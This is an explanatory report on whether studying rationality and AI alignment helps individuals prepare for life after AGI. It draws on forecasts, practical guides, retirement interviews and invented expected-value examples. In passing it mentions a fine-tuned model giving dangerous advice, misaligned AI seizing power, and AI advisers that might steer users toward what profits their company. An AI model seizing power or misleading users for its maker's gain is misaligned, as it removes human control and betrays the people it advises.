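# Why some people study rationality and AI alignment to prepare for life after AGI, and the case against it

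## What the preparation is and the argument for it

Some people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within their lifetime study rationality and AI alignment partly to prepare for their own lives after it arrives. They learn how to reason and forecast well, and why AI systems behave as they do, without planning a career in either field. They want to understand what is happening, make good decisions in unfamiliar situations, and notice when a person or an AI system is misleading them.

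Ruth, a hypothetical example, is thirty-four and keeps the accounts of a housing association. Two evenings a week she writes probability forecasts for the coming months and scores her old ones. On a third evening she reads alignment papers, skipping the mathematics she can't follow. She doesn't plan to join an AI safety organisation and doubts that one would hire her. But she expects AGI before she retires, and she thinks she may later have to decide whether to take a treatment that adds decades to her life, whether to let a device permanently alter her moods, and what to do with her savings in an economy that no longer needs accountants. An AI system will probably advise her on all of these decisions.

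Some real people resemble Ruth. In *thoughts on the eve of agi* (2025), a student doubts that a beginner could contribute much to alignment within six years. The student sorts the likely futures by whether a bystander's choices would matter in them, and decides that it is worth working out now, rather than later, what to want from life. But the student's plan is to meet more people, try more things and learn more subjects, and it doesn't single out forecasting or alignment.

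### The terms

AGI here means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and "post-AGI" means the time after such AI exists. Other writers draw the line elsewhere. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that the term often serves as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable system. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes to check it with the batteries of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. The definition in *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* (2026) is economic: AI that performs the large majority of economically valuable cognitive work at or above human level. The same essay separates four milestones that people tend to run together:

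- AI that does office work remotely, where humans can cheaply correct its mistakes
- AI that runs long tasks with little oversight
- AI that speeds up AI research itself
- AI that replaces most cognitive labour across the economy

These distinctions matter to Ruth because her job could change a great deal at the earliest milestone, while the treatment she wonders about probably has to wait for AI that does biology well, which might come years later. She can't tell when either will happen from forecasts of when AGI will arrive (called "timelines").

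Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and the study of that problem. It is hard because developers can only train a system to behave well where they can check its behaviour, and good behaviour there does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In an example from *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously*, Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure computer code, and the resulting model gave dangerous advice on questions that had nothing to do with code.

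People who prepare this way use "rationality" to mean the deliberate practice of forming accurate beliefs and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Much of the teaching happens on and around LessWrong, a web forum. Ruth's forecasting is a typical exercise, and it gives her a numerical check on her confidence. If about seven in ten of the things she gives a 70% chance come true, her confidence is well calibrated. If only five in ten do, she is overconfident.

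That leaves judgement, which covers two abilities. One is knowing what one wants from a choice, and the other is telling whether advice or work is sound. Suppose the AI adviser recommends the life-extending treatment. Ruth needs the first ability to decide whether she wants another eighty years and what she would give up for them. She needs the second to tell whether the adviser has the risks right and whether the company behind it profits if she says yes. A person can be good at either one and bad at the other. For example, someone who is good at spotting bad arguments may have no idea what to do with a long life.

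### Three kinds of personal preparation

Personal preparation is anything a person does now mainly to make their own life go better during or after the arrival of AGI. Published advice mixes three activities: building money and position, becoming resilient to disruption, and improving one's judgement.

Money and position include savings, shares, land, a useful citizenship, skills that people will still pay for and well-placed friends. The best-known case for acquiring them is *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. It argues that once AI can replace human labour, the other inputs to production will matter more relative to labour, and those who already hold power will become more effective and harder to dislodge. In a later note correcting two common misreadings, the author explained that "capital" was meant to include factories and data centres as well as money, and that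 the main worry was less about inequality between people than about a society with weaker reasons to care about people at all.

Some people who expect AGI see little reason to save for it. John-Clark Levin's *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026) begins by telling readers to take the family trip to Italy now. He reasons that they will be so much richer if AGI goes well that today's savings will add little, and that they may be dead if it goes badly. When a commenter recommended accumulating capital instead, Levin answered that most readers would not have time to save enough to live on, though he endorsed an emergency fund.

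Resilience means getting through a rough period unharmed. Levin's list includes copying irreplaceable files to offline drives. *The Personal Implications of AGI Realism* asks readers to imagine being hit by a truck a few years before superintelligence (AI far beyond the cleverest humans) arrives, and recommends looking both ways before crossing the road. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* defends ordinary life on similar grounds. He points out that a normal future could still happen, and that people who live as though it couldn't tend to exhaust themselves and lose touch with everyone else, which leaves them badly placed to help if they get the chance.

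Judgement gets less attention. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* covers it through advice to build an information network and practise "information hygiene", alongside advice on saving, land, citizenship and resilience. None of Levin's eleven recommendations concerns checking whether an AI's advice is sound. The nearest are to find slow pleasures before AI makes quick ones irresistible and to cultivate virtues, including wisdom, but both have more to do with wanting the right things.

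The rest of this report still deals mainly with judgement, because it is the part of personal preparation that might call for studying rationality and alignment. Other parts, such as saving money, don't require knowing how AI training goes wrong.

### The argument in five premises

Put in the first person, the case for what Ruth does is this:

1. AGI may come in my lifetime.
2. In some of the futures that follow, my own choices affect how I fare.
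3. Those choices need judgement that I cannot simply obtain from an AI.
4. Study now builds that judgement.
5. The study is worth its cost, to me and to others.

This five-step argument is a reconstruction from essays, forum posts and interviews whose writers often go on to recommend something else. No single canonical text sets out all five steps, and few people hold the argument in exactly this form. The closest summary of the motive is in *Taking AI risk seriously thoughts by Andrew Critch*, Raymond Arnold's write-up of conversations with Critch, who worked at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. It says that even people who are not committed to saving the world have an interest in understanding what is happening, so that they are not "completely lost" in a decade or two.

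Premise 1 is only that AGI *may* come, so Ruth can accept it along with any of the forecasts below. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in January 2024, whose combined answer was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, when Ruth would be about fifty-five. Levin is much bolder and puts the chance of AGI above 50% before 2030 and above 80% before 2037. Mowshowitz is more cautious and considers it plausible that progress stalls or regulation keeps AI from changing very much during our lifetimes.

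The choices in premise 2 are mostly post-AGI opportunities, meaning options that advanced AI would open to individuals, such as a much longer life, changes to one's own mind, or new uses of wealth. *The Personal Implications of AGI Realism* takes its examples from an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who imagines a doubled human lifespan and greatly enhanced thought and feeling. Such choices would matter more under lock-in, a state in which early decisions or distributions of power become very hard to change later. Someone who can try a treatment and stop needs good judgement less than someone who must make a single irreversible decision. But the premise also requires that ordinary people have these choices, and even in a world with many such options, other people can control who gets them.

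Premise 3 looks the weakest. If AI outperforms skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, that presumably includes giving advice, so people could just ask it. The usual answer is that a person still has to decide which adviser to trust, and can't settle that by asking the adviser. But an AI might also help people work out what they want, which is a separate problem from telling good advice from bad. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggests that developers could train AIs to help users reflect on their own values. If that worked well, Ruth could postpone much of her soul-searching until such AIs were available.

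The sources mostly assert premise 4 without arguing for it. *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* holds that the ability to tell when a model is right and when it is confidently wrong comes only from doing hard work oneself, together with heavy and varied use of AI. To warn against relying on impressions, the essay cites a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools while believing that they were faster. The tools have changed since then, and although the trial shows that people misjudge AI's help, it is not evidence that evenings of forecasting would correct this. The Critch write-up holds that the situation is so complicated that understanding it requires quitting one's job and concentrating on it full time. If so, Ruth's three evenings a week may help her very little.

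Premise 5 then weighs everything up, and a little algebra shows how. Let *p* be the chance that AGI comes in Ruth's lifetime, *q* the chance that her choices then affect how she fares, and *r* the chance that those choices need judgement she cannot get from an AI, each given the one before. Let *g* be how much better off her study would leave her in that case, *b* the benefit that the study brings her whether or not AGI comes, and *c* its full cost, including anything other people lose because she spent her time this way. The study is worth it when

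*p* × *q* × *r* × *g* + *b* > *c*.

With made-up values of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 for the three chances, their product is 0.084, or about one in twelve. For the preparation to be worthwhile, the gain *g* would have to be about twelve times the sacrifice that remains after subtracting the everyday benefit. That is not absurd if some evenings of study could improve a decision about decades of life. The argument can therefore hold even at long odds, but a large imagined gain can also easily make a weak case look strong.

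*What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously* makes a related complaint, that the argument for preparing early because unneeded preparation does little harm can justify almost anything. It therefore recommends only steps that would be worth taking even if nothing transformative happened for fifteen years. Asked about "no regrets" steps, Mowshowitz similarly says that a person should have taken all of them anyway. This makes the advice safer but weakens the argument for preparing for AGI, because if *b* alone exceeds *c*, Ruth should study forecasting for the same reasons anyone should, regardless of AGI.

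### Three objections and where they land

The futility objection is that nothing a private person learns now will change how they fare once AGI exists. It applies to premise 2 if everyone will share the same fate, or if a few powerful people will decide it for them. The student in *thoughts on the eve of agi* says this of futures in which AI, or whoever first controls it, seizes power. The objection can also apply to premise 3. *Don't Become a Plumber* imagines a superintelligence diagnosing the pipes and directing a human through an earpiece, so that the plumber's judgement, once scarce and well paid, becomes abundant. Finally, the objection applies to premise 4 if this sort of study doesn't improve anyone's judgement.

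The charge of selfishness is that a person who thinks AI may endanger everybody should not be preparing chiefly for their own benefit. The charge of distraction is that the same hours would do more good as direct safety work, meaning research, policy or other work meant to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe for everyone. Both are objections to premise 5, particularly its last three words. The distraction charge relies on claims like one in *Why AGI could be here soon*, a careers primer from 80,000 Hours, that relatively few people work on the risks, so doing so is likely the highest-impact option for anyone who might be able to help. Arnold, commenting under the Critch write-up, doubted that the selfish and altruistic courses always differ. He thought that in many possible worlds the best way to survive is to put one's effort and money into making AI go well for everyone, though he marked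 these comments as off the cuff and very low confidence.

None of these objections addresses premise 1. The people who dispute it see the technology differently. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects treating it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. That view still allows for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. A reader persuaded by the essay could therefore still expect upheaval and have reason to save money or learn new skills. But that reader would not share Ruth's reason for studying, which is that she might take life-changing advice from a machine that can outthink her.

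## Where the motive came from and what its holders do

A person can want to think more clearly for their own safety without having any view about AI. A gambler who posted on LessWrong as patrissimo argued for clear thinking on grounds of personal safety in *Individual Rationality Is a Matter of Life and Death* (2009). Patrissimo reported having faced a serious risk of death at least twice by failing to think clearly, and surviving only by luck. Patrissimo was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued on the same forum against treating rationality as a martial art, a skill that each person trains for self-defence. Patrissimo's counterexample was poker, where people pay a lot of attention to reading opponents, but veterans know that it matters far more to read and control themselves.

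A commenter under the post agreed that a completely irrational person is heading for ruin, but doubted that more training does much for the people who seek it out. The commenter thought an ordinary clever graduate who never learns the techniques taught on the blog *Overcoming Bias* misses only a few extra ways of avoiding death, and most of those the commenter could think of involved medicine.

That comment bears on *g*, Ruth's gain from studying. An accountant who already reads critically may not have much left to gain from forecasting exercises, except for decisions where one mistake could kill her or have consequences she can't undo. Medical decisions are a big exception for Ruth because she may be offered a life-extending treatment. Still, the 2009 argument is only a reason to practice forecasting, not to spend a third evening on alignment papers.

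### Understanding AI for one's own sake

Raymond Arnold supplied a reason nine years later in *Taking AI Risk Seriously* (2018), the Critch write-up. Most of the post is meant to recruit people. Critch complains that he can't delegate complicated assignments because hardly anyone understands both the technical theory and the politics between organisations, and he wants more people to put in the time to become useful. The private motive comes up repeatedly, though only in passing. Arnold addresses readers who don't want to organise their lives around reducing the risk and would just like not to be "blindsided". Critch's advice to learn technical material comes with a similar note that it also suits people who only want to protect their own lives and careers from sudden upheaval.

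Arnold's urgency came from a forecast that had changed quickly. In 2016 he would have put AGI anywhere from 25 to 100 years away. By 2018 he found ten years plausible, twenty quite possible and thirty quite likely. He admitted that a "somewhat embarrassing chunk" of the new forecast came from what clever people he respected seemed to think, and he saw a decent chance that those people were picking up their confidence from one another. This is an awkward starting point for anyone who wants to become harder to mislead. But it weakens the call for recruits more than it weakens the private argument, because premise 1 holds even if AGI arrives much later than Arnold forecast.

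The post's fullest argument for private benefit is about who should pay for the thinking. A donor who gives someone two or three years of living costs to study AI takes a large risk, because it is very hard to tell in advance who will use the time well. Critch reasons that people who live off their own savings take a smaller risk. The world may soon change a great deal, so it is in their direct interest to have thought about it at length, even if they never contribute anything to AI safety. The comparison is sensible, but it assumes that the thinking benefits the person who does it, and Ruth would like to know whether that is true before she starts.

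Critch recommends a course of study that overlaps only partly with Ruth's. He wants people to think about how minds work and to follow AI development by reading the latest publications from DeepMind and OpenAI. They should know enough statistics to feel the difference between 0.1% and 1%. Most technical work also needs calculus, and machine learning needs linear algebra. He wants people to understand the field, but he doesn't expect everyone to become an AI researcher. People who can't face the mathematics can rely on technical people who seem to predict the future well, but their own plans will then be less flexible. Ruth, who skips the equations, is in roughly this position. Forecasting isn't on Critch's list, but it would help her because she needs to know how to score predictions to choose experts by them.

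Critch also recommends practice at planning. A person writes down a plan and the reasoning behind it, then has two to four people who think in different ways read it. If they all agree that the plan makes sense, that is some evidence that it does. Ruth could do this with her pension. It takes almost no effort, and it tests a real decision directly, which her forecasting scores and alignment reading don't do.

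His advice to study full time, which other readers criticised, comes with three conditions. The person should have enough savings to live comfortably for three years, should already be able to direct their own open-ended study, and shouldn't be in the middle of something comparably important. The study might take six months to two years. Arnold closes with much less demanding suggestions. He proposes spending three hours thinking about AI and one's own plans, then trying a whole weekend, then regularly setting aside large blocks of time. Ruth could do all of that and keep her job. But Critch thinks a four-hour block differs in kind from scattered half-hours, so on his view she might do better to swap her three evenings for one long Saturday.

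### A reader asks what to do

Several months later Arnold copied the post to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. A reader asked what "understanding the situation" would concretely look like for someone with no altruistic aims. The reader could recall only two suggestions, saving money and investing in certain companies, both from a podcast interview with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The reader asked whether the idea was to think for several years and then act on some part of a list like that.

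Arnold gave four answers, all tentative and none of them on Critch's behalf:

- In many possible worlds the selfish plan is simply the altruistic one.
- In some worlds it might matter to have skills that shape what happens, such as skilled programming. He had in mind something like Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy run by software copies of human brains. Only some people could realistically take this option.
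- If the change is spread over one to four decades, shares in the right companies or institutions might help a person do well in the meantime.
- Getting psychologically ready for the world to change dramatically may help in itself, and may make it easier to seize sudden opportunities.

None of these is the study of rationality or alignment. Psychological readiness comes closest, but a person could presumably have plenty of it without reading an alignment paper. Arnold did say that the right answer depends on how the world is shaped, which is complicated enough that Critch told people simply to think about it for weeks or months. So to the question "what would I do with the understanding?", he replied in part that you need the understanding to find out. He has a point, because anyone choosing between shares and programming lessons needs some idea of how fast the change will come and who will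 control it. But his reply doesn't give Ruth a particular decision that the study would improve, so she has no easy way to tell whether the study is working.

In *Call to Vigilance* (2021), Holden Karnofsky responded to the same uncertainty by recommending preparation. The essay closes a series of blog posts arguing that this could be the most important century in history. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. But he thought too many questions remained open about which actions would help and which would do harm, and he said he felt underqualified and ignorant about what to do next. So instead of the usual call to action, he asked readers to take the few steps that looked robustly good and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act when the time came. They could learn about AI, science and national security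 policy, move their careers towards relevant work and get to know others who shared their concerns.

The purpose was to help the world, and the essay doesn't appeal to the reader's self-interest. Karnofsky included a form for readers to fill in so that people like him could find them when a suitable job opened up. A private person can use the same reasoning, because someone who doesn't yet know which moves are good does well to keep their options open. But Karnofsky's readers could expect someone with a vacancy to tell them when to act, while Ruth would have to recognise the moment herself, possibly while a company was trying to sell her something.

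### The practical guides

More recent writers have given the concrete advice that Arnold's reader wanted. Zvi Mowshowitz begins *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) by telling readers to work out for themselves what they predict about AGI if the question will affect their major decisions or keep them awake. He thinks AGI is very likely to end in disaster if it comes reasonably soon, but he tells them not to adopt that view on his word or anyone else's. He had watched an earlier group of people live as though the end were close, and he thought their beliefs made little physical sense and had spread largely because people took their cue from those around them. He asks his readers to consider whether the same thing is happening again.

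Most of the guide is about ordinary life. He advises readers to keep saving, start a business if they want to, have children, and, on the margin, learn to code. He advises against investing in AI companies that might be short of funds, since this would speed up the technology. To prepare for a world that AI has transformed without killing everyone, he suggests good health, good habits, and staying flexible and grounded. He adds that in some such worlds no preparation would be needed, and in others it would help to have capital.

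His advice on debt shows the kind of judgement he wants. Suppose someone expects the world to end or become unimaginably rich before 2033, and takes out a large loan due that year. If they plan to repay it in case 2033 turns out to be normal, they have to start saving now, so they gain very little by borrowing. If they don't plan for that, they will be in real trouble if their timing is off by a few years. He therefore advises against large debts other than a mortgage, even for people who are very worried. Ruth could test almost any part of her plans the same way, by asking what she will owe, and to whom, if the forecast is wrong.

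Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave more weight to money and position. According to an AI-generated abstract of Todd's *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), he recommends saving heavily in case wages collapse, making some targeted investments, and taking on long-term debt at a fixed rate. He suggests citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth from AGI, such as the United States or a close ally, in case that country shares it out. He also recommends a safe place to live outside the cities, a supportive community and mental fortitude. He advises putting goals that depend on timing first, such as emigrating or getting a promotion. To improve judgement in high-stakes decisions under uncertainty, he recommends building a network of well-informed people and developing one's own understanding of AI trends.

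Todd gave judgement more room when he discussed the same subject on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in August 2025. Going by the episode's chapter marks, personal preparation takes up about 33 minutes. Saving and land together get a little over seven of them, the information network gets three, and "information hygiene" gets nearly eight, more than any other topic in that part of the conversation. If the network and information hygiene both count as judgement, about a third of his spoken advice concerns it. That count is generous, because a good network mainly helps a person know whom to believe. This is valuable, and probably more realistic for most people than checking the technical claims themselves, but it is a different skill from working out whether a piece of advice is sound.

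Levin's *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* is mostly about everyday life, and many of his recommendations change the timing of ordinary decisions. A 35-year-old on a motorcycle thinks they are risking about 45 more years of life, but if medicine improves as Levin expects, they may be risking several times that. People who will live to 200 can hike in the Andes later, but should spend time with their grandparents first, because their grandparents may not survive to benefit from the new medicine. A patient told they will never walk again should take this to mean "not for 5–20 years", and should often put staying alive ahead of a risky treatment today. The privacy advice also depends on timing, since an affair that nobody notices in 2026 might come to light in 2031, when an AI finds the couple in the background of a stranger's food video.

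These recommendations depend on forecasts, and some would do much more harm than others if the forecasts were wrong. Someone who gives up motorcycles and visits their grandmother loses very little if AGI never arrives. But Levin also tells readers not to rush into having children, because he expects fertility medicine in the 2030s to make childbearing in one's forties roughly as routine as it now is in one's thirties. A woman who waits because of that prediction may learn that it was wrong too late to do anything about it. Mowshowitz gives nearly the opposite advice and says that missing out on children is deeply sad. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a short guide on the Effective Altruism Forum that recommends all three of these writers, disagrees most with Levin's advice on children.

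Following that guide would also cut Ruth's plans back the most. It deals with severe but survivable disruptions to daily life, and recommends spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on resilience, then going back to helping prevent the bad outcomes. Ruth spends about 150 evenings a year preparing. She could reply that she is preparing for different things, since a store of supplies won't help her decide about a treatment that alters her moods. Even so, people who take AGI as seriously as she does have looked at what an individual should do about it, and most of what they recommend would take no more than two weeks and a savings plan.

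The disagreement over children gives some support to studying. A reader can't follow all three guides, and has to decide which forecasts to trust and what to do if they fail. That is a reason to want better judgement in 2026. None of the guides addresses the harder question of whether a person would still need it once a much better adviser existed.

### What they have done with their money

Journalists who have asked people expecting advanced AI how they live have mostly asked about money. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) profiled several of them in the months after GPT-4 came out. Joshua Clymer had taken a gap year from Columbia University, where he studied mathematics and computer science, and didn't expect to go back. He thought AI would very likely replace most jobs within two decades. He had gone to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit,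 to help prevent a catastrophe and, as he saw it, to work in the field while the job still existed. Since both motives favored the same choice, we can't tell from it how much the second one mattered to him.

Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center, wasn't paying into his 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account. He wanted money he could get at in an armed conflict or some other disaster, a reason that had little to do with expecting to die. But as Mowshowitz noted in his guide from the same year, an American who empties a retirement account early loses 10% plus the tax due and waits about a week, and the tax advantages can outweigh that penalty after a few years. For someone in his late twenties, as Hendrycks was, a 401(k) seems a fairly cheap way to save for retirement while keeping access to the money.

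Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who studies AI, and his wife Sharon had not opened a college savings plan for their children, who were eight and six. They expected AI to be smarter than most humans by the time the children reached college age, and took an unusually expensive holiday instead. Sharon said that most people looked at them as if they were crazy. The children are now about eleven and nine, so it is too early to tell whether the couple were right. Everyone Marketplace spoke to who thought an AI revolution was coming conceded that they might be wrong.

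Business Insider later put the retirement question to six AI safety experts. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, summarised their replies:

| Person | Estimate of the risk | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of human extinction over the next century, unless humanity fundamentally changes course | Keeps saving for retirement |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime, mostly in the next 2 to 20 years | Keeps planning for retirement |
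| David Krueger, Evitable | More than 50% chance of extinction, potentially within five years | Says the risk has influenced major personal and professional decisions |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | More than 50% chance of extinction within a decade | Has paid nothing into his 401(k) since leaving Google about ten years ago |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades, including 5% in the next few years | Saves more than before |
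| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | A catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without adequate precautions; extinction possible | Has kept a conservative investment strategy |

The most pessimistic of the six still saves, and so does Gleave, whose estimate is far lower. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, since they cover different events over different periods, and Yampolskiy's and Kirsch's depend on what people do in response. The size of the risk also doesn't settle whether to save, because people who expect powerful AI soon tend to think both extinction and losing their jobs to AI are more likely. The first makes saving less attractive, since they may not live to spend the money, while the second makes it more attractive.

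The two can cancel out, as a made-up example shows. Suppose Ruth lowers her chance of reaching retirement in a world where money still works from 90% to 30%. Each pound she saves is then worth a third as much to her on average. But suppose she also expects that in such a world she would have earned nothing since her forties. If that made each pound matter three times as much to her in retirement, she should save exactly what she saved before. Yampolskiy's stated reason resembles the second half of this example, since he holds that even a small chance of survival makes financial security important. Gleave expects superintelligent AI to make employment less certain and saves more because of it. Mowshowitz saves for a different reason, the peace of mind that a funded retirement gives him and his family now.

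Soares has a precedent in the nuclear strategists at the RAND Corporation, who, Mowshowitz recalls in his guide, were famous for not paying into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He thinks this may not have been so crazy, given what historians now know about the close calls of the Cold War. It still turned out to be a mistake for anyone who lived to retire. Posters in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, disagreed about whether to save. One would save only if retirement were five to ten years off, while another thought that people who expect early AGI should buy shares in AI and chip companies in case money still mattered afterwards.

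Six people are too few to generalize from, and Business Insider warned that they don't necessarily represent AI researchers and that nobody should take their choices as recommendations. In January, seven experts on personal finance and AI had told the same publication that people should keep saving even if AI transforms the economy. Still, the interviews count against a private student's hope that understanding AI risk will settle practical questions. These six probably know as much about how AI could go wrong as almost anyone, yet they reached different answers about an ordinary pension. Their knowledge may well have made each of them better at explaining their own answer, and Ruth might value that.

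The evidence here doesn't show how many people study rationality or alignment for Ruth's reasons. The reporters chose people who work on AI or are married to someone who does, and asked what they had done with their money and careers. They would miss somebody who reads alignment papers after work, tells nobody and keeps paying into a pension, and such a person has little reason to write a forum post about it. Even with a survey, it would be hard to separate the motives of people like Clymer, who want both to help and to be ready. Researchers would have to ask whether they would keep studying if they were certain they could never help.

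## In which futures private preparation could pay

Ruth's plan works only if she learns something useful before she needs it and her own decisions then affect her life. How long she has to learn depends on when AGI arrives, and as of November 2026 forecasters' dates differ by more than twenty years.

### How long Ruth has

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has some of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, though the forecasters themselves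 are urging companies to slow down.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, got a much later answer in the spring. According to Lee's Korean article on how to score such predictions, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), the Institute defined AGI as AI that beats a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human's cost. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the expert panel's median date was 2050, when Ruth would be fifty-eight. AI that could automate all white-collar work would meet this definition if it were cheap enough, so different definitions probably don't explain most of the gap.

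Wording can matter a great deal in other surveys. The 2,778 researchers who gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047 gave a much later median date, just after 2100, for machines that could fully automate all human work. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mention this in a footnote to *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee asks how anybody will score that prediction in a year's time, and Ruth, who scores her own forecasts, should probably ignore it.

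The short timelines have also changed a lot. In February 2026 the *AI 2027* team judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace in their scenario and moved their AGI forecast back to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). By April one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains. In August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly and felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later they concluded that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their August model.

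They changed their minds mainly because of a report METR published on 5 November, after studying Anthropic's internal research for eleven weeks. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But outsiders can't easily check this. Several of the models are unreleased, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress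 had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

There is still some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts, including those of the Institute's panel, on which he sits. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. However, he and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This matters to Ruth because AI could master a mathematics benchmark years before a clinic can offer her a new treatment.

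If each of her study evenings lasts two hours, Ruth studies for about 300 hours a year. That would give her roughly 340 hours before the start of 2028 and almost 7,000 by 2050, though by then much of what she read in 2026 about particular AI systems would be out of date. On either forecast, it makes sense to begin with whatever is useful quickly and stays useful, so she doesn't have to decide which forecast is right before she starts.

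### Where her choices would count

The futility objection is right if AI kills everyone, because nothing Ruth learns for her own benefit would save her. The student in *thoughts on the eve of agi* thought a misaligned AI was more likely than not to seize power, but was becoming less confident of this.

In a future where AI changes little, Ruth would also gain little beyond the everyday benefit of thinking more clearly. *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a survey in which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. If AI progressed moderately, respondents expected it to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Even if it progressed rapidly, only the AI industry insiders expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year. So a person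 can expect something close to AGI fairly soon and still doubt that it will transform ordinary life before 2030.

It is harder to say whether private preparation would help if abundance reaches everyone. If a government or a benevolent AI gives everybody a comfortable life, Ruth won't have needed her savings. But she might still have to decide whether to use the life-extending treatment and the mood-altering device. She might face those decisions sooner because both are free, and she could have more chances to choose badly.

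Private preparation could still be useful in a future where a few people or one AI system hold all political power, provided they leave people to run their own private lives. Ruth couldn't influence the society around her, but she would still have to decide whether to live another eighty years. If the rulers decided who receives the treatment, her judgement about it would be useless.

The last possibility is a world where people's choices greatly affect how they fare, because some options cost money, some are dangerous, and nobody chooses for them. The argument for studying is about this future.

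According to the Effective Altruism Forum guide that recommended a week of preparation, there is no point in preparing for the death of everyone, and little point in preparing for a world that carries on as normal. That leaves futures in which things go badly wrong but an individual can still do something about it, with AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks as the main candidates.

The reasoning is good, but Ruth's middle band is different because she is preparing for different things. Stored food would be valuable in a pandemic, while judgement about irreversible treatments would matter most in a peaceful world with many such treatments. She can still use the filter if she applies it separately to each preparation she might make.

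### An example with invented numbers

How wide the band of futures has to be depends on how much Ruth plans to study. Suppose her choices matter in 20% of futures, and a 500-hour course would benefit her as much as 2,000 extra hours of free time in those futures but do nothing for her in the rest. Its average benefit is 20% of 2,000, or 400 hours, which is less than the 500 hours it takes. If a 40-hour course would be worth 500 hours to her in the same futures, its average benefit is 100 hours, so it is well worth taking.

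All of these numbers are made up, and the verdict changes with the first one:

| Chance that her choices matter | Average return on 500 hours | Average return on 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 25 |
| 10% | 200 | 50 |
| 20% | 400 | 100 |
| 25% | 500 | 125 |
| 40% | 800 | 200 |

The long course breaks even at a 25% chance and the short one at 8%. But if Ruth can choose between them, she should want a chance of at least about 31% before choosing the long one. It takes 460 more hours than the short course and adds 1,500 hours of value in futures where her choices matter, and 460 ÷ 1,500 is about 31%. At 28%, the product of the earlier made-up values of *p* and *q*, the long course leaves her 60 hours ahead and the short one 100.

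The example has so far assumed that Ruth's own judgement is needed whenever her choices matter. If an AI could often supply that judgement, she would have to multiply the chance by *r* as well. With the earlier value of 0.3, the chance drops from 28% to 8.4%. The long course then returns 168 hours, far fewer than it takes, while the short one returns 42, slightly more than it takes. Everyday benefits would strengthen the case for studying. If the chance were 20%, the long course would break even if it also brought her 100 hours' worth of ordinary advantages, such as fewer bad purchases.

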